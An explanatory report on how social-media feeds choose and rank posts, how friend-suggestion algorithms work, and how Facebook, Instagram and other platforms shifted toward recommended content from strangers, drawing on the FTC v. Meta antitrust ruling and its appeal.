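# From chosen recommendations to injected content: social-media feeds and user autonomy

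## What is a feed, and who decides what goes into it?

A social network is an online service where people publish posts and read or watch what others publish. Users of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter) each have an account, which they can connect to other accounts. Following is one-way, so a fan who follows a singer receives the singer's posts without the singer having to do anything in return. Friendship on Facebook is mutual and requires both people to agree. Together, these connections form the social graph.

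A feed is the scrolling list of posts that an app shows when someone opens it. The first social networks filled it with whatever a user's friends and followed accounts had posted, with the newest at the top. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* traces the use of "timeline" for a feed to that period.

Feeds now also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case against the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the US District Court for the District of Columbia described Facebook's feed as a mix of posts from friends, posts from accounts the user followed, and posts by strangers that Facebook's software predicted would interest the user. The court used Meta's terms, "connected content" for posts from accounts a user has friended or followed and "unconnected content" for posts from all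 other accounts.

Meta counts posts from groups that a user has joined as connected, which seems fair, since joining is also a choice. A stranger's post that appears because a friend commented on it is harder to classify. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, who compared five platforms' feeds for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, call such posts "indirectly connected". On the plain definition, the post is unconnected because the user chose the friend but not the author.

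Users ask for some unconnected content, as when they search for a recipe and find mostly strangers' posts. Injected content is the narrower class of unconnected posts that an app places in the main feed by default, without a request. Companies label it "recommended" or "suggested".

How much of a feed is unconnected depends on what one counts. The District Court found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends, and wrote that even the main feeds "now mostly display unconnected content". Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives a lower unconnected share for Facebook. Of US feed views in the second quarter of 2026, excluding ads, 49.6% went to connected posts, 36.6% to unconnected posts and 13.8% to a remainder that includes events and logging discrepancies. The court's "mostly" therefore looks too strong for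 Facebook's feed. The court cited a finding that original posts from friends make up fewer than 15% of what users see there, but that figure leaves out followed Pages and groups. Meta's count is also skewed, because it ignores how long people spend on each post. Under the report's companion guide, a video counts as viewed even if the user never watches it, so a friend's photo that someone scrolls past counts as much as a stranger's video they watch for two minutes. The court's time figures also cover the whole app, including the tab for Reels, short videos that come entirely from unconnected accounts.

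### Sources and order

Every feed depends on two decisions: which sources to include, meaning whose posts can appear, and how to order the posts. Posts can be ordered by time or by a computed score, and ordering them by score is called "ranking". People use the word "algorithm" for both decisions, but a company can change either one without changing the other.

Facebook runs separate systems for posts from sources the user has chosen and for posts from elsewhere. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes software that gathers posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups, uses a lightweight model to narrow them to about 500, predicts how the user will respond to each, and sorts them by score. The system described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* starts with a portion of Facebook's public content, then predicts and sorts in much the same way. Posts from both systems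 go into the same feed. A user who dislikes seeing strangers' posts is objecting to which posts are gathered, so better sorting will not resolve the complaint.

X changed the order of posts in its Following tab but still drew them from accounts the user had chosen. The main tab, For You, mixes posts from followed accounts with recommended ones, while the Following tab, as X describes it, shows posts only from accounts the user follows. Elon Musk, X's owner, announced that Grok, the company's AI model, would rank the Following tab as well. Social Media Today reported that some users disliked the change, though Musk said they could still see posts in unfiltered time order. By March 2026, according to Axios' *Clean your feed* (2026), the tab opened on "popular" posts, and desktop users could switch it to "recent".

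The order of posts matters a great deal because few people reach the end of a feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that Instagram users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. For the reader, ranking a post 400th has much the same result as excluding it.

Narayanan also describes three models of how posts spread, which real platforms combine. The models differ mainly in who picks the sources. In the subscription model, the user picks them by following accounts. In the network model, the followed accounts also pick, because they can reshare posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Neither Facebook nor Twitter allowed this at first. In the algorithmic model, software selects posts by predicted engagement, and following an account may have no effect on the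 feed.

### Why advertising rewards time and activity

Engagement is recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting and sharing. According to Narayanan, it is central to ranking partly because it can be measured quickly. A company may want revenue, or contented users who come back next year, but its software cannot use either goal to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because the user reacts to each post, or does not, within seconds.

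Meta earns more when users spend longer in their feeds. Facebook and Instagram charge users nothing, and Meta makes its money by auctioning slots in the feed to advertisers. By the District Court's account, its advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. The share of posts that are ads is called the "ad load". If the ad load were one in five, a user who scrolled through 100 posts would see 20 ads, and a user who scrolled through 150 would see 30. Meta could also raise the ad load, but ads reduce the time people spend on the platform. When Facebook showed a small group of users no ads, they spent 7% more time on it, which the court read as a slight dislike of ads. Either change brings in more money, but longer sessions do so without increasing the share of ads in the feed.

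User activity makes money for a different reason. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy explain that video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers per view, so they benefit when users spend more time watching. Facebook and X more often charge for an action, such as a click or a purchase, so they benefit when users are in the habit of tapping on things. Time or activity can fall when a platform pursues the other. Total views and engagement on YouTube fell after the company began to maximise watch time in 2012, and time spent on Facebook fell after it gave priority to interactions such as comments and reactions in 2018.

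### Four degrees of choice

A user can have more or less say in whether a post appears in their feed. The cases can be grouped fairly well by what the user has to do beforehand.

Searching takes the most effort and gives users the most control, because their query limits what the software can return, although the software still ranks the results. With recommendations, Narayanan observes, the platform has almost complete control.

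The platform plays a larger part when a user accepts a suggestion. X's *Account Recommendations* describes a system that suggests accounts to follow during sign-up and elsewhere. The company's software picks the candidates, but an account is added to the user's connections only if the user chooses to follow it.

In a ranked feed of followed accounts, the user chooses the accounts and the software chooses among their posts. Meta calls this connected content "content you've chosen to see", which is a slight overstatement because people choose accounts, sometimes many years earlier, and then receive whatever those accounts publish. In the antitrust case against Meta, the District Court described longtime users' friend lists as often outdated archives of people they once knew.

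Users see injected content without having requested either the post or its author. They can object afterwards by hiding a post or tapping "Show less", and the software uses what they have watched and liked to pick what to show next. People disagree about whether watching one video amounts to choosing more like it. They also disagree about what all this means for autonomy, which is roughly the ability to govern one's own conduct by reasons one would endorse on reflection.

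### One user, ten posts

Suppose Rosa follows four accounts: her sister, an old schoolmate, the city library and a bakery. Ten posts are available this evening, five of them by strangers. The software scores each post out of 100 to predict how likely Rosa is to engage with it. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Author | Age | Score for Rosa | Views so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early closing on Saturday | Library (followed) | 10 minutes | 12 | 40 |
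| Dog on a skateboard | Stranger | 30 minutes | 71 | 3 million |
| Photo of a new flat | Sister (followed) | 1 hour | 83 | 25 |
| Grumble about a late train | Schoolmate (followed) | 2 hours | 20 | 30 |
| How to rescue a sourdough | Stranger | 3 hours | 90 | 200,000 |
| Celebrity wedding | Stranger | 4 hours | 35 | 9 million |
| New rye loaf | Bakery (followed) | 5 hours | 55 | 600 |
| Row about local rents | Stranger | 6 hours | 64 | 50,000 |
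| Can anyone lend a ladder? | Sister (followed) | 8 hours | 30 | 15 |
| Football goals | Stranger | 9 hours | 5 | 5 million |

Rosa looks at four posts and puts her phone away. What she has seen depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What Rosa sees, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Search for "sourdough" | Sourdough |
| Followed accounts, newest first | Library, flat, train, rye loaf |
| The same, once she accepts a suggestion to follow the sourdough baker | Library, flat, train, sourdough |
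| Followed accounts, ranked for Rosa | Flat, rye loaf, ladder, train |
| All accounts, newest first | Library, dog, flat, train |
| All accounts, ranked for Rosa | Sourdough, flat, dog, rents |
| All accounts, most viewed first | Wedding, goals, dog, sourdough |

The user sees her sister's request for a ladder only when software ranks posts from the accounts she follows, because in time order eight hours of newer posts would hide it. But the same ranking makes her miss the library's notice. When strangers' posts also compete on predicted engagement, as they do in the main feeds of Facebook and Instagram, only one post in four in her feed comes from someone she follows, though the sourdough clip may well be what she enjoys most that evening. The newest-first list of posts from all accounts seems manageable here only because the example has so few posts. On a real network, strangers' posts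 would displace her sister's photo almost at once.

### What "turning the algorithm off" can mean

No feed could literally let people switch the algorithm off, since sorting posts by time is also an algorithm, if a very simple one. Yet public debate about feeds often focuses on a promise to do this. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, described a draft law that the Australian government put forward in September 2026 as letting users opt out of content algorithms. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines a recommender system broadly enough to include automated systems for "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed" (reproduced in Prighter, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*).

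People who speak of "off" may want posts in time order, posts only from accounts they follow, or no profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to infer someone's interests or traits.

A feed can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. X's Following tab on its "popular" setting is limited to followed accounts, but it ranks posts partly by the user's past interactions rather than showing them in time order. A newest-first list of every public post requires no user profiles, but almost all of its posts come from strangers. Facebook's Following view comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Meta describes it as showing posts from followed accounts only, newest first, with no recommended content.

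Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as Verfassungsblog (2023) summarises it, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not use profiling. The alternatives vary from app to app. Instagram users can see posts from the accounts they follow in time order, according to the digital-rights group Xnet, but they must select that view again each time they open the app. TikTok announced in *An update on fulfilling our commitments under the Digital Services Act* (2023) that Europeans who switched off personalisation would see popular videos from their own area and around the world in the For You feed, while their separate Following and Friends feeds would go into time order. Rosa's For You feed would then look much like her most-viewed list, with the wedding, the goals and the dog at the top. It would involve no profiling, but it could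 also contain nothing from the accounts she follows.

*My Feed, My Way* (2026), a proposal from the Prime Minister of Australia, would let users choose whether their default feed includes "personalised content recommended by the algorithm". TikTok's popular videos are recommended but not personalised, so if this wording is read narrowly, a user who opted out could still open the app to videos from accounts they don't follow.

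## How did early friend suggestions work, and how far did users choose them?

Social networks recommended people before they recommended posts from strangers. Someone who joins a network starts with no connections, so their feed is empty, and searching for friends by name is slow. LinkedIn, a professional network, began suggesting contacts in 2006 under the heading "People You May Know". DJ Patil, who helped build the company's data team, writes in *Building Data Science Teams* that LinkedIn invented the feature so that new users wouldn't have to search for people they knew.

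Facebook adopted the idea and the name in 2008. In a 2018 history of the feature for Gizmodo, the journalist Kashmir Hill dates the announcement to May, though sources differ on the month. Whitney Hess, who reviewed the feature on a blog in its first week, found three friends of friends in the margin of the homepage and a link to a longer list. Hess knew 16 of the 27 people on that list.

Twitter added suggestions later. In *WTF*, the engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues recall that a team of three began work on "Who to Follow" in spring 2010 because users faced an "excessive burden" in putting together an interesting feed by themselves. On 30 July, Singletary (2010) announced the launch to outside developers in *Discovering Who To Follow through the Twitter API*. Twitter still called the feature "Suggestions for You" at the time.

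### From friends of friends to a ranked list

The software first has to narrow down the candidates, because a network of 100 million members contains about 5,000 trillion possible pairs, far too many to score one by one. Slides from a LinkedIn talk at the software conference QCon (2018) describe the usual shortcut of starting with friends of friends. If Alice knows Bob and Bob knows Carol, Alice may well know Carol. Someone with 200 friends who each have 200 friends has at most about 40,000 such candidates, and usually far fewer because friends' circles overlap.

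The next step is to score the candidates. The simplest score is the number of mutual friends, but a mutual friend who has 2,000 friends is much weaker evidence that two people know each other than one who has only 20. Designers can account for this by giving less weight to mutual friends who have more friends.

Suppose Rosa joins a network where friendship is mutual. Her friends are her sister (who has 20 friends), an old schoolmate (50), a wedding photographer (500), a DJ (1,000) and a local councillor (2,000). The software is comparing three candidates for her next friend suggestion. The numbers in this example are again invented.

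| Candidate | Friends in common with Rosa | Plain count | Sum of 1 ÷ friends | Sum of 1 ÷ log(friends) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Sister, schoolmate | 2 | 0.0700 | 0.59 |
| Ben | Photographer, DJ, councillor | 3 | 0.0035 | 0.44 |
| Carla | Schoolmate, DJ | 2 | 0.0210 | 0.40 |

A plain count of mutual friends puts Ben first. If each mutual friend instead counts for 1 divided by their number of friends, Ana comes first with 1/20 + 1/50 = 0.07, and Ben drops to last. Dividing a person's score by five, Rosa's number of friends, gives the chance of reaching that person by picking one of her friends at random and then one of that friend's friends at random. The chance is 1.4% for Ana and 0.07% for Ben. PageRank, a well-known method for scoring web pages, also uses a random walk, and Gupta and colleagues describe such walks as a basis for recommending contacts.

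The last column applies a gentler discount, using the natural logarithm of each mutual friend's number of friends. Ana still ranks first, but Ben moves ahead of Carla. If the page has room for only two names, the designer's choice of formula decides whether Rosa sees Ben or Carla.

Neither discount would have helped Alex Pham much, the reporter who wrote the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook Foes, and other social networking quirks*. Facebook kept suggesting Tom Ham, a video-game reviewer who had stopped speaking to Pham after appearing in one of Pham's articles. The two had 69 mutual friends, many from the industry they both covered. Mutual friends are good evidence that two people move in the same circles, but not that they want to hear from each other.

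Software can use other kinds of evidence too. LinkedIn's slides list schools, employers and skills. According to Gizmodo, Facebook engineer Lars Backstrom explained in 2010 that his system also considered how recently mutual friendships had formed, because a cluster of new ones suggests that a group of people has just met offline.

Finally, the software ranks the candidates. LinkedIn's slides include the chance that a user will send an invitation and the chance that the other person will accept it. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a new connection. If Rosa is 30% likely to invite a former colleague, and the colleague is 40% likely to accept, the colleague scores 12%. If she is 60% likely to invite a celebrity who accepts 5% of invitations, the celebrity scores 3%.

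### Uploaded address books

Facebook used address books to find connections missing from its friendship graph. When people signed up, Facebook offered to look for anyone they had emailed. It also kept the addresses, and within a year of the launch some users were alarmed to see suggestions of people they had emailed years before. According to the Canadian Privacy Commissioner, cited by Gizmodo, Facebook started to disclose this only after a 2012 investigation by the Commissioner's office.

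An address book also contains information about people who never agreed to upload anything. If a friend of Rosa's uploads a contact list that includes her work email, Facebook can attach the address to her account, where she can't see it. The software can also infer that two people listed in the same phone may know each other. A person familiar with Facebook's early work told Hill that engineers at first followed the rule "Don't suggest the mistress to the wife" and avoided suggestions based only on this inference.

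Hill suspects that Facebook later abandoned the rule. In 2017 it suggested Rebecca Porter to Hill. The two had no Facebook friends in common, but Porter turned out to be Hill's great-aunt by marriage. As Hill reported in Gizmodo's *Facebook Figured Out My Family Secrets, And It Won't Tell Me How*, the company refused to explain the suggestion, citing privacy. It said only that it used more than 100 signals and that no single signal would trigger a suggestion. Hill later theorized that Porter and Hill's stepmother both had contact details for the same relative. That would fit the facts, but Facebook never confirmed it.

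### What accepting a suggestion did

A suggestion added a person's posts to a user's feed only if the user agreed to connect. When Twitter launched its suggestions, it told users to click "follow" if they liked one and "hide" if they did not. On Facebook, the suggested person also had to agree. Users could undo a connection they regretted. Injected posts, which came later, appear without this agreement.

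Facebook put friend suggestions in users' feeds without being asked. Adweek's *Facebook Promoting "People You May Know" More* describes feed items about a newcomer the user might know, with a link to add them. Facebook's help text, quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Is Part of Facebook Broken?*, also said that suggestions would appear "even as News Feed stories". Users could therefore find a stranger's name and face in their feeds, though not the stranger's posts.

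The companies also worked to make acceptance more likely. LinkedIn first displayed its suggestions in advertising slots, where, according to Hill's history, they drew the site's highest click-through rate up to then. This is decent evidence that people found them useful or at least intriguing, but clicks also depend on position. LinkedIn slides from KDD (2012), a data-mining conference, report a fivefold difference in job applications between suggestions in the centre of the page and those in the right-hand column. Those suggestions were for jobs rather than contacts, but position probably mattered for contacts too.

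Facebook had a commercial reason to want more friendships. "People with more friends use the site more", Backstrom said in his 2010 talk. Patil writes that Facebook worked out how many connections a new user needed in order to stay, and designed the site to get people to that number sooner. The current system is also built to encourage requests. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024), it predicts how likely a user is to send one friend request and then send more from the same row of suggestions. Users choose whether to send requests, and many presumably want more friends. But Facebook was counting on them to use the site more as a result, and they had no particular reason to know that.

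### What users could not refuse

Users could turn down a suggested person, but they had much less say over whether they received suggestions or appeared in other people's. LinkedIn users complained about this early on, in replies to Adam Nash's *People You May Know on LinkedIn* (2008). Nash, a LinkedIn employee, wrote cheerfully about the feature but would not say how it worked. Several readers replied that it "creeped" them out because it had found people they could see no link to. Nash answered that there was "no harm in seeing a name and deciding not to connect with them", and that a new "close" button would remove any name for good. One reader objected that this trivialised legitimate concerns about privacy.

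Hill's reporting for Gizmodo describes cases in which a friend suggestion itself did harm, so the right to decline it came too late. A woman Hill calls Flora told a man she met through a dating app only her nickname. He harassed her with messages for months, and then learned her real name when Facebook suggested her to him. Flora couldn't decline the suggestion because Facebook made it to him. A psychiatrist found that Facebook was recommending her patients to one another, probably because they all had her contact details. Facebook also suggested to another user, Kevin Kantor, the man who had raped him, with whom he had three mutual friends.

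These cases don't show how common such harm was, but Hill's records give some idea of how often the software suggested strangers. Over one summer Facebook suggested more than 1,400 people, of whom Hill knew about 200, or 15%. Hess had recognised 59% in the first week. Each figure comes from a single user, but a decline is to be expected, because once people have added most of their acquaintances, the software has mainly strangers left to suggest.

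Facebook would not let users opt out of friend suggestions. It told Gizmodo in 2017, "An opt out is not something we think people would find useful", but some users asked how to turn the feature off, installed a browser extension to hide it, or complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The companies had a better case for keeping their methods secret. Nash argued that people could abuse the algorithms if LinkedIn published them, which is true of many ranking systems. But an off switch would reveal nothing about the method, so the need for secrecy is no reason to deny users one.

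Meta now lists several controls. Users can dismiss a single suggestion or hide the whole unit to see it less often. They can also limit friend requests to friends of friends, in which case Facebook suggests their profile only to those people. That setting would have protected Flora if she and the man had no friends in common. Meta lists no way to turn the feature off. One of the signals it lists for suggestions is whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details. The user did not choose this, and the listed controls do not address it.

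### How accepted suggestions changed networks

Even welcome suggestions changed whom people connected with. In *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, Malik and Pfeffer (2016) examined friendships in New Orleans before and after Facebook introduced People You May Know. The average number of new friendships per day nearly doubled, and the average proportion of triangles that each new friendship completed rose by 63%. Something else may have contributed, since this was a comparison over time and not a randomised experiment, but friend-of-friend suggestions should produce more triangles.

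LinkedIn provides stronger evidence because its engineers randomly gave different users different mixes of suggestions as they adjusted the algorithm. A team led by Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and Guillaume Saint-Jacques of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used five years of this data to test a theory by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, according to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*. The theory holds that acquaintances, or weak ties, are especially useful for finding work because they hear of openings that close friends do not.

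The experiments ran in 2015 and 2019 and covered more than 20 million people. Some versions of the algorithm led users to form more weak ties, and others fewer. The team measured a tie's strength by the proportion of contacts two people shared and, separately, by how often they messaged each other. It attributed a job move to a tie when one person joined the other's employer at least a year after the other had worked there and at least a year after the two had connected.

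In the raw data, stronger ties went with more job moves, but that comparison is unreliable because people who are about to change jobs may also build their networks differently. When the team looked only at differences in ties that the random assignment had caused, weaker ties led to more job moves. The chance of a job move rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten and then fell. When the team measured tie strength by messaging, the ties with the least contact increased job moves the most. Weak ties also led to more job applications in software-heavy industries, while strong ties did so in industries that use little software.

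Users could ignore LinkedIn's suggestions, and each new connection still required both people to agree. But the version of the software a user happened to receive affected whom they connected with and, in some cases, where they later worked. A friend who introduces people to each other has a similar influence, so this didn't make the connections unfree. Unlike a friend, though, LinkedIn made suggestions to millions of people and varied them at random.

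The result on jobs may not apply to networks that people use for other purposes. In choice experiments with 19,923 American users, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) found that people valued weaker ties more on LinkedIn and X, and stronger ties more on Facebook and Instagram. A mix of suggestions that helps someone find work could therefore make Facebook less valuable to them.

Suggestions also affected who became popular. Su, Sharma and Goel studied Twitter's network around the launch of Who to Follow and found that users at every level of popularity gained followers from it, but the most popular gained far more than average. LinkedIn's software similarly sent prominent members more invitations than they could answer, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*. LinkedIn responded by lowering the scores of people with many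 unanswered invitations, and separately gave infrequent users equal representation in the suggestions. Without any user changing a setting, the second change raised the number of connections made to infrequent users by 4.8%.

In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of connections per person more equal, but in the long run made it substantially less equal. The effects could persist after the suggestions were switched off, partly because the connections people had already accepted influenced which new ones they formed on their own.

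## How did feeds fill up with posts from accounts users do not follow?

Facebook had no feed when it opened in 2004. To see what a friend was up to, users went to the friend's profile. In September 2006 the company launched News Feed, which collected friends' updates into one list on the homepage. Within days, hundreds of thousands of users had joined a Facebook group protesting it.

Users objected to Facebook announcing their updates to all their friends. Friends could already see on someone's profile that a relationship had ended, but only if they went to look. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologised that same week. The company kept News Feed but added settings for which actions it would announce, which gave users back some of the control they had lost over who noticed what they did. They still decided whose updates they saw, because the feed drew on their friends rather than strangers.

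The feed also saved people from checking one profile after another. Even the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which later sued Facebook's owner as a monopolist, describes the feed as an improvement driven by competition from the rival network MySpace. The description appears in the FTC's *Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), which, despite its title, is one side's account of the evidence.

### Ranking came before strangers on Facebook and Instagram

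Facebook next changed how it ordered posts. By late 2009 its default view showed a selection of posts that its software predicted the user would like, and users had to switch to a second view to see the newest posts first. Twitter introduced ranking as an option in February 2016 and made it the default within weeks, though users could turn it off. Instagram announced a ranked feed in March 2016 and did not let users switch back to chronological order until 2022.

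The usual justification for ranking posts was that people had too many to read. This was fair, since someone who follows 500 accounts and looks at 30 posts will miss most of what those accounts publish, and may prefer to miss the dull posts. But it doesn't explain why companies later added posts by strangers, which save no time for a user who already has too much to read.

In 2014, Twitter started adding posts to users' timelines from accounts they did not follow, including posts that people they followed had marked as favourites. Until then, a user who disliked what appeared in the timeline could unfollow whoever had posted or reshared it. That no longer worked reliably, because some posts now came from accounts the user had never followed.

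On Instagram, Meta first changed which accounts it suggested. In 2018, the company feared that Instagram's growth would draw people away from Facebook. According to the FTC, it responded by recommending more public figures to Instagram users in place of real-life friends. Users still had to accept each suggestion, but as they followed more celebrities, their friends' posts made up a smaller share of the feed, even when it contained only accounts they had chosen.

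### TikTok's feed without friends

When TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, new users could start watching without first finding people to follow, as they had to on Facebook or Twitter. Its For You page picks videos from across the app by predicting what each user will want to watch next.

Users gained convenience and variety from this change but lost much of the power that following an account had given them. TikTok still lets people follow accounts and add friends, but few use it mainly for that. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that people spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in the For You feed. The Friends tab accounts for only 1% of video views, according to testimony that the FTC cites.

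Instagram moved towards the same model in stages. In 2018 it tested recommended posts below a notice telling users they had seen everything new from the accounts they followed. It launched the feature in August 2020 as "suggested posts". At that point users saw strangers' posts only if they kept scrolling past the end of their own feed, so Instagram was offering extra posts when they might otherwise have stopped.

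The same month, Instagram launched Reels, its copy of TikTok's short videos, and Facebook added Reels in 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the company put Reels into every tab of the app, including the main feed. Strangers' videos now appeared among friends' posts, so users could no longer avoid them by stopping at the end.

### The revolt of July 2022

Meta made recommendations central to both apps in 2022. The FTC's *Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025) cites a strategy document from that June about a "discovery engine", software that finds posts from outside people's own connections. In July, Facebook turned its opening screen into a Home tab with more recommended posts and created a separate Feeds tab, which showed posts from the friends, groups and Pages users had chosen, newest first. Users had to open the Feeds tab themselves, while the recommended posts appeared by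 default.

Meanwhile, Instagram was testing a full-screen feed that looked much like TikTok, and was also showing more recommendations. Tati Bruening, a photographer, started a petition to "make Instagram Instagram again", and Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, two of the most followed people on the app, shared the message. Mosseri defended the changes in a video, but two days later, on 28 July, he announced that Instagram would end the full-screen test and temporarily show fewer recommendations while it worked on improving them.

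The retreat was small: users got the old layout back and saw fewer posts from strangers for a while, but they got no permanent way to refuse them. In the same week, Zuckerberg told investors that recommendations from accounts users did not follow made up about 15% of Facebook's feed, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023.

Meta's staff drew a lesson from the complaints, writing in an internal document, which the FTC quotes without a date, that recommendations "should not displace friends and family content". But the share of Americans' Instagram time spent watching Reels more than tripled between February 2023 and January 2025, according to the District Court, and on Facebook it more than doubled over almost the same period.

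### What the court figures measure

The antitrust case produced the most detailed public figures on how much content from friends people still see. Several of these figures sound similar but measure different things.

| Measure | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Americans' time in the whole app spent on friends' content, early 2023 | About 22% | About 11% |
| The same share, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
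| Friends' original posts as a share of posts seen in the main feed, as the court found in 2025 | Under 15% | 5% |
| Another Meta calculation of friends' share of posts in the main feed, January 2025 | 25% | Not given |

The first two rows are comparable. The District Court wrote that the share of time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram over the two years, which fits starting points of about 22% and 11%. The lower rows count posts rather than time and cover only the main feed, so the 22% and 15% figures for friends' content on Facebook should not be read as a decline.

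Instagram's 7% is higher than its 5% probably because the time figure also covers Stories, the posts from friends and followed accounts that disappear after a day. The two counts for Facebook's feed differ by at least ten percentage points, and the higher is nearly double the lower. The court thought this might be because the higher count includes posts that friends reshare. Whether a friend's reshare of a stranger's video counts as "friends' content" depends on the definition used. The FTC complained that Meta's classifications were too restrictive.

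People probably spent fewer minutes on their friends' posts, not just a smaller share of their time. For the minutes to have held steady as the share fell, total time would have had to grow by about 29% on Facebook and 57% on Instagram in two years, which would be very fast for apps that most Americans already used. The FTC cites data suggesting that Reels mostly added to the time people spent in Feed and Stories instead of replacing it. But Feed now contains strangers' posts as well, so people can spend as long there as before while spending less time on their friends' posts.

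None of these figures directly measures injected content, because posts from followed celebrities and shops can also replace posts from friends. Zuckerberg's 15% figure from 2022 is a closer measure, as is Meta's later count, in which unconnected posts made up 36.6% of US feed views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures may use different definitions or cover different countries, but they suggest that the share has more than doubled, as Zuckerberg said it would.

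### The ruling and the appeal

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, arguing that the company had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC said that Facebook and Instagram competed in this market only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, because people do not go to TikTok or YouTube to keep up with their families.

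Meta replied that the market no longer existed in that form, and its strongest evidence was the change in its own feeds. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the District Court ruled in Meta's favour. He held that the FTC had to prove a current or imminent violation, that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that it has no monopoly in this wider market. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the ruling did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly when it made the purchases.

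The FTC had anticipated the argument with a comparison to groceries. If the only supermarket in a town starts selling pet food, it competes with pet shops, and pet food may come to fill much of its customers' baskets, but nobody can buy the ingredients for a lasagne at a pet shop. Likewise, the FTC argued, Meta could add any number of strangers' videos without giving people another place to share with friends. The FTC called it "perverse" that Meta might escape liability partly because it had neglected friends' posts.

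The comparison is valid but limited. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by the FTC, over 90% of Facebook users and over 80% of Instagram users said they used the apps partly to keep up with friends and family. But the court was asking what people would turn to if Meta's apps got worse, and someone who spends most of a session on short videos can find much the same videos elsewhere.

In January 2026 the FTC announced an appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia. Its lawyers argued that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta was a monopolist when the agency sued in December 2020, as Koenig reported in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). At that time Instagram had offered Reels for only a few months and Facebook had not yet launched them, so Meta would have had a harder time arguing that its apps were mainly for watching strangers'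 videos.

Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold the ruling. In its brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta put friends' posts at under 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. These figures are repeated from the trial, so they don't show how the feeds changed after 2025. Later that month the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, filed a brief supporting Meta. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument, according to the cover of that filing, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. In early October the FTC was still pressing to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

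### Did friends stop posting?

Meta attributes the change to how its users share. As smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, more people could send a photo to a group chat of close friends instead of showing it to 1,000 acquaintances, and many came to prefer that. The District Court accepted that this left Meta with too few friends' posts to fill its feeds. Instagram employees had written in an internal presentation, "We are running out of" friends-and-family "inventory to show our users", and thought their ranking system was unlikely to be the cause.

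The FTC disputed that people were switching, and pointed out that messaging and public sharing had both grown over time. It noted that 139 million Americans posted on Facebook in 2021 and produced 73 billion Feed posts and Stories. That is about 525 for each person who posted, or more than one a day. This evidence doesn't refute the court's account, because one year's totals cannot show a trend, a few prolific users may account for much of the total, and long-term growth is compatible with a recent decline.

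A better objection is that the feed affects how much people post. Rosa's sister asked whether anyone could lend her a ladder. If the software shows most of her friends strangers' videos instead, she will get fewer replies and may not bother to ask next time. Instagram's own tests gave this some support. According to the FTC, the presentation that described the shortage also reported that when Instagram boosted friends' content in experiments, people spent more time in the app, interacted more and posted more.

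So the shortage was probably real, but Meta had some influence over it, partly because it decided where to put its engineers. In an internal document that the FTC quotes, employees wrote that they had "pulled from" Stories to move resources to Reels, even though they thought Stories did a lot to bring people to Facebook and get them sharing.

### TikTok, time and advertising

Competition from TikTok explains the speed of the change and the form it took. The District Court found that Meta added Reels to keep users from leaving for TikTok, and a TikTok document cited in the ruling describes Reels as a response meant particularly to win back young adults' time. Faster and cheaper mobile data had made it practical to watch video anywhere, and better AI could find, among millions of clips, one that a particular user would like. TikTok had shown how much people would watch if an app combined the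 two. TikTok later told Australian regulators that its own videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

TikTok did not start the change, however. Twitter was adding strangers' posts four years before TikTok launched in the United States. The FTC also showed that the time each daily user spent on Feed and Stories had largely levelled off on Facebook by 2017 and on Instagram by early 2018. Meta therefore had a reason to look for something else to show people before TikTok had much of a following.

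That reason was commercial. By 2021 Facebook had over 233 million monthly users in the United States and Instagram over 208 million, in a country with about 250 million internet users. Meta had few Americans left to sign up, so it needed its existing users to spend more time on its apps. Friends post only so much in a day, but strangers post "billions" of items, in Mosseri's word. Instagram's planners wrote in 2021 that they were "hitting a ceiling" for time in Feed and Stories and that further growth would come from entertainment and video.

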